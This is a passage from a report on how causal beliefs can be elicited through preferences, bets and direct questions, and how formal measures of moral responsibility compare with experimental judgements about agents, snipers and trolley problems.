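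Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to play music at night. R is 1 if the music is on, and W is 1 if her neighbour is awake. Both are currently 0. Music is worth 3 to her, and waking the neighbour is worth −5. She may believe that the music would wake him (W = R), or that the walls are too thick for him to hear it (W = 0). To find out which she believes, we ask her to compare three interventions: only playing the music, playing it and ringing the neighbour's doorbell until he wakes, and playing it and giving him perfect earplugs.

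| Intervention | Utility if she believes W = R | Utility if she believes W = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R←1 | −2 | 3 |
| R←1, W←1 (doorbell) | −2 | −2 |
| R←1, W←0 (earplugs) | 3 | 3 |

If she is indifferent between the first two, she thinks the music would wake him even without the doorbell. If she is indifferent between the first and the third, she thinks he would sleep through the music. In Halpern and Piermont's test, someone believes that setting Y to y would make Z equal to z if she is indifferent to adding Z←z to that intervention.

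The test also shows the direction of the link. Ringing the doorbell without playing music is worth −5 to her. Adding R←0 leaves the value at −5, while adding R←1 raises it to −2, so she thinks that waking the neighbour would not turn on the music.

Halpern and Piermont also let people rank conditional plans, such as "if the neighbour is a heavy sleeper, play music; otherwise do nothing". This makes it possible to apply the test to one situation at a time. They then require the preferences to satisfy five axioms:

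- **Cancellation.** Suppose two lists of plans contain the same interventions, the same number of times, in every possible situation. Then she can't prefer every plan on the first list to its counterpart on the second. Among other things, this rules out preferences that go round in a circle.
- **Model uniqueness.** In each context, she thinks only one combination of values is possible for the endogenous variables before she intervenes.
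- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that passes the indifference test.
- **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- **Recursivity.** The causal links that the test reveals never form a loop.

They prove that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. That is, there is a causal model, a probability for each context and a utility for each complete outcome such that she prefers one plan to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

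They also state the converse, that anyone who maximises expected utility in this way satisfies the axioms, but this isn't quite right. Suppose another tenant believes W = R and cares only about her neighbour's sleep. While he is asleep, only R = 0 passes the test, because turning on the music would wake him. Once he is awake, she doesn't care about the music, so both values of R pass. By Halpern and Piermont's definition, this change means that W affects R. R also affects W, which makes a loop, so she violates Recursivity even though her causal model has no loop.

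### When is the model unique?

The preferences determine a single causal model if and only if exactly one value passes the test for each variable after each intervention. (This applies only to situations that she thinks possible, since her preferences can't tell us anything about the others.)

The first tenant meets this condition, but a third tenant might enjoy music and not care whether his neighbour wakes. All three interventions in the table would then be worth 3 to him, whatever he believes about the walls, so we couldn't infer from his preferences whether he expects the music to wake anyone. This is a serious limitation for judging responsibility, because people who don't care about the harm they do are among those whose beliefs we most want to know.

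Even when an agent's preferences determine a unique causal model, they don't determine her probabilities, because utility in Halpern and Piermont's theorem can depend on the context as well as on what happens. Suppose one tenant gives probability 0.5 to her neighbour being a light sleeper. Another gives it probability 0.2, but whatever happens matters four times as much to her in that case as in the other. Each tenant gives the two cases equal weight (0.5 each for the first, and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 each for the second), so they rank all plans the same way. To tell them apart, we have to assume that how much they care doesn't depend on the context. Definitions of responsibility compare probabilities, so they need this assumption.

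Model uniqueness also excludes people who are unsure about the equations, such as the doctor who thought her drug had a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. We can include her by making the danger an exogenous variable, as before. She would then have to rank plans such as "if the drug is dangerous, withhold it", which she can do without knowing whether the drug is dangerous.

### Bets on the results of interventions

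*Causality* (Schenone, 2017) uses bets to separate what people believe from what they care about, as the statistician Leonard Savage did in the 1950s. The agent first chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature. She then chooses a bet on the variables she did not set.

This helps with the tenant who doesn't care about his neighbour. We can offer him a choice between £10 if the neighbour wakes and £10 if a spinner lands on red. Suppose that with the music on, he is indifferent when red covers 60 per cent of the spinner, and with it off, when red covers 10 per cent. Then his interventional probabilities of the neighbour waking are 0.6 and 0.1, so he believes that the music raises the probability by 0.5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure uses this difference.

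Schenone says that X causes Y if there are two policies that set X to different values, set every other variable except Y to the same values, and lead the agent to different beliefs about Y. He proves that, given some further axioms, exactly one causal diagram represents the agent's beliefs, and it has an arrow from X to Y if and only if X causes Y in this sense. He therefore derives the diagram from a definition of causation, whereas Pearl starts by assuming a diagram.

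However, the diagram and the probabilities don't determine the equations. This matters for definitions that use the agent's probability of *causing* an outcome, because interventional probabilities only set upper and lower limits on how often an act makes the difference. Halpern and Piermont's method can recover the equations but needs an extra assumption to recover the probabilities.

Bets can misrepresent beliefs. A kind tenant might refuse to bet on her neighbour waking because she would feel bad about winning, and her refusal would make her look more confident than she is that he will sleep. Schenone isn't troubled by such difficulties, because his "decision-maker" is a researcher's statistical model, and he considers it irrelevant whether real people obey the axioms.

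Both methods also involve asking about far more options than anyone has. With three variables that each take two values, there are 27 interventions, since we can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone. A plan can prescribe a different intervention in each of the eight possible situations, so there are 27⁸, or about 280 billion, possible plans. Nobody would need to ask about all of them, but Ambuehl and colleagues still consider the number of choices impractical.

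They also describe a more modest approach by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen, who ask what we can learn about the causal beliefs of someone who controls one variable and cares about one outcome. An employee, for example, may control only his effort and care only about his pay. If we know his utilities, and his choices and his causal diagram have a suitably simple form, we can work out which common causes he believes in and the shortest paths he thinks lead to his pay. But this assumes he fits his model to the data without mistakes.

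### Asking people directly

Researchers can also ask people what they believe. Ambuehl and colleagues compare three ways of doing this: collecting numbers, collecting verbal explanations and having people draw diagrams.

Verbal explanations are the most natural evidence of a person's causal beliefs, but they are hard to translate into a model. In one study, people explained in full sentences why inflation had risen, and two research assistants turned each answer into a causal diagram. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, the other drew it 77 per cent of the time. Their diagrams were identical for only 51 per cent of the answers. When one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21 per cent of the time. Courts rely heavily on what people say, and they often need to know whether a defendant foresaw an indirect route to the harm.

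Asking people for numerical probabilities is more precise but takes many questions. With three yes-or-no variables, it takes 24 questions to get the probability of each one under every way of setting one or both of the others. With five variables, it takes 400.

In Ambuehl and Jindi Huang (2025), participants interacted with a system of three yes-or-no variables for 100 rounds. They then stated a full list of probabilities, with and without interventions, and drew the causal links they believed in. The stated probabilities predicted their choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the stated probabilities. It would therefore be unwise to judge people by the diagrams they draw.

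A long list of questions can change the beliefs it is meant to measure. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues compared two ways of finding out how people think everyday objects work in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, answering questions about each possible link led to more accurate models, perhaps because it made people consider links they would otherwise have missed. That helps a teacher, but a judge needs to know what the agent believed when she acted. If we ask the hotel guest how likely a short circuit was, we introduce a variable that may not have been in her model when she pressed the switch. The accident may also have changed her beliefs, as the results of the bounty changed the governor's in Halpern and colleagues' example.

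### Do the beliefs fit a causal model?

Ambuehl and Huang also tested whether each person's list could have come from a causal diagram, or from a weighted average of several. For example, suppose the tenant plays music on half of all nights. Her neighbour wakes on 60 per cent of the nights with music and 10 per cent of the others, which makes 35 per cent of nights overall. Someone who has seen these figures and thinks the music wakes him should give probability 0.6 to his waking if we turn it on and 0.1 if we turn it off. Someone who thinks the music has no effect should give 0.35 both times. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that it has an effect should give 0.5 and 0.2. But no weighting produces 0.5 and 0.1, since 0.5 requires a weight of 60 per cent on the music having an effect and 0.1 requires a weight of 100 per cent.

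The participants' lists were about three times closer to the best-fitting average than random lists were, but much of the variation remained unexplained. So people's beliefs fit causal diagrams only roughly, and random answers are a low standard. Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, have registered an online experiment to study the same question and to test whether people with wrong models make the mistakes that theories of learning predict.

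Definitions of responsibility can still apply to some people who fail the test. To pass, people must read the right numbers off the data once they have chosen a diagram, whereas an epistemic state can contain any probabilities. Someone who answers 0.5 and 0.1 fails, but we can still say she expected the music to raise the probability of waking the neighbour by 0.4.

Another experiment in the survey, by Musolff and Zimmermann (2025), raises a harder problem. Participants knew that one of two models determined the outcome but didn't know which. When they had to work out each model's predictions themselves, they used only the more likely model, although they still acknowledged that the other might be true. If the doctor reasons this way, she will say that her drug has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous but prescribe it as if the probability were 0. Her stated beliefs imply that her patient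 has a 0.06 probability of dying, but the calculation she made implies that the patient is safe. It seems right to judge her by her stated beliefs, since she had the information she needed and failed to use it.

### Typical and atypical agents

The definitions in this report are mostly proposals about how we should judge people, so experiments on how we do judge people can't directly refute these proposals. But the papers that propose them often appeal to common judgements, and Beckers cites one line of experiments in support of his measure.

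Psychologists have found that when an outcome requires two people's acts, observers tend to see the person who acted out of character as more of a cause. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, suggest that observers are judging by what each person knew. If one person always does the same thing, the other can predict it and so has a better idea of what his own unusual act will lead to.

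They tested this in four experiments:

1. Participants judged the atypical agent to be more of a cause, and also to be better placed to foresee the outcome.
2. When the atypical agent had no such advantage, participants saw no difference in causation.
3. The same pattern appeared when the agent's knowledge carried over to a new situation.
4. Participants were more likely to infer that the atypical agent wanted and intended the outcome if he was better placed to foresee it.

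The second experiment is the most important because it separates unusual behaviour from knowledge. Their earlier paper, *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* (2019), also found no difference in judged causation when both agents were equally uncertain.

Beckers reports that the judgement reverses when one act is enough for the outcome, and people hold the typical agent more responsible. He says that Kirfel and Lagnado have trouble explaining this and his own measure explains both patterns. We can check this with two snipers, a reliable one who thinks his colleague will fire with probability 0.1 and an unreliable one who thinks the same with probability 0.9. If the victim wears armour and it takes two bullets to kill him, each sniper's shot raises the probability that the victim dies, and that the sniper causes the death, from 0 to the probability that the other fires.

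| | One bullet is enough | Both bullets are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sniper | 0.9 + α | 0.1 + 0.1α |
| Unreliable sniper | 0.1 + α | 0.9 + 0.9α |

The order does reverse, whatever the value of α. The measure also fits Kirfel and Lagnado's second experiment. If both bullets are needed and each sniper, not knowing the other's habits, gives the other a 0.5 chance of firing, both score 0.5 + 0.5α, even if one of them hardly ever fires.

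This supports the order of the scores but not their size. A stricter test would use the ratio between the scores. When both bullets are needed, the unreliable sniper's score is nine times the reliable sniper's for every α, so Beckers can't adjust α to fit whatever ratio people give. When one bullet is enough, the ratio depends on α. If people then held the reliable sniper twice as responsible, α would have to be 0.7.

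Another problem is that Kirfel and Lagnado asked people about causation, while Beckers's measure describes responsibility. On his theory, causation is a yes-or-no matter that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so people who answered the question in his sense would have called both agents causes and drawn no further distinction between them. He has to suppose that they were judging responsibility instead. This is plausible, since Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, note that most studies have asked about either causation or responsibility and found parallel effects.

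### Rare balls and ignorant agents

Beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because similar effects occur with objects that have none. In an experiment in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, a man draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from one and a blue ball from the other. He gets both. People rated the green ball as more of a cause when green balls were rarer, and as less of a cause when blue balls were rarer.

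If we replace beliefs with the actual chances in Beckers's formula, the green ball scores b + αb, where b is the chance of drawing a blue ball. This explains why the green ball's rating falls when blue balls are rarer, but not why it rises when green balls are rarer, since the chance of drawing a green ball isn't in the formula. Beckers could reply that his measure is only for agents, and Kirfel and Lagnado's second experiment suggests that people treat agents differently. But then the measure explains a pattern in judgements about people, while the same pattern in judgements about balls needs, at least in part, another explanation.

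Other experiments vary the agent's knowledge more directly. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, repeated and extended twelve studies of people who break rules. The original studies had found that observers think rule-breakers act more freely and more intentionally, and are more of a cause of what follows. Researchers disagree about whether these judgments are due to the broken rule or to what the rule-breaker had in mind, so it matters whether the person knew what he was doing.

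*The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (2024) describes studies of people who didn't foresee the harm they caused. Participants more often held someone responsible if he knew what would happen than if he didn't. If he didn't know, they held him responsible more often when he had had a chance to find out. This fits the view that we should judge people partly by the evidence they ought to have looked for.

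The same studies found that participants were more lenient towards someone who had wanted to learn about the risks for other people's sake, even if he never learned about them and the harm still occurred. They were harsher towards someone who didn't want to know. Two such people can have the same beliefs about the outcome and make the same choice, so no comparison of their probabilities can distinguish them, and every formula in the earlier sections gives them the same score. They differ in what they cared about, as did Joan and the sniper who was certain that his colleague would fire.

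### Fitting a measure of blame to data

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, wanted to let automated systems calculate blame without an expert writing a causal model for each case. Their program uses records of past decisions to learn how likely each decision and outcome is in each context. It then estimates people's utilities by assuming that they choose each option with probability proportional to its expected utility, and puts the results into Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

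They tried the program on 100,000 simulated decisions about lung cancer patients, 7,446 records from a game about managing a team, and 360 answers to trolley problems. In the trolley survey, each participant considered 30 combinations of possible victims, so the answers came from only 12 people. Participants could do nothing, flip a switch (which worked with probability 0.6), push whoever was on the side track in front of the trolley (probability 0.8), or sacrifice themselves (which always worked).

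The program learned to predict these choices well. In all 30 combinations, it gave the highest probability to the decision that most participants had chosen. The utilities are harder to assess. Hammond and Belle found that they closely matched how often each potential victim survived, but acknowledge that both sets of numbers came from the same choices.

Players in the team game also reported how happy they were with the results, which gave Hammond and Belle an independent check. If people choose in proportion to expected utility, the most popular strategies should have made players happiest, but there was no clear relationship between a strategy's popularity and players' happiness. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may not have had time to learn which strategies worked, or may have described their strategies inaccurately. Whatever the reason, utilities inferred from those choices are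 poor evidence of what the players wanted, and the formula requires utilities to calculate the cost of each alternative.

Some of the blame scores look sensible. In one trolley problem, 100 people are on the main track, and the group on the side track may be the agent's family. When the probability that it is the family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's blame for the family's deaths if he flips the switch rises from 0.264 to 0.554. His blame for the 100 deaths if he does nothing falls from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them is now more likely to kill his family.

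But the first two scores are too high. The switch works only 60 per cent of the time, so the probability that flipping it kills the family is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 in the first case and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the second. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can't exceed these figures, since the discount for cost can only lower them. The program must have overestimated how well the switch works, perhaps because few participants chose to flip it towards their own family. The scores also use probabilities learned from participants' pooled answers, so they don't reflect any one person's beliefs.

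Hammond and Belle never asked the participants whom they would blame. They say a proper test of the scores might need an extensive survey of people's opinions. Instead, they checked that the scores were zero where they should be and higher where more blame seemed due. The close fit in the trolley survey is therefore evidence that the program can predict what people would do, but not that people assign blame by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.
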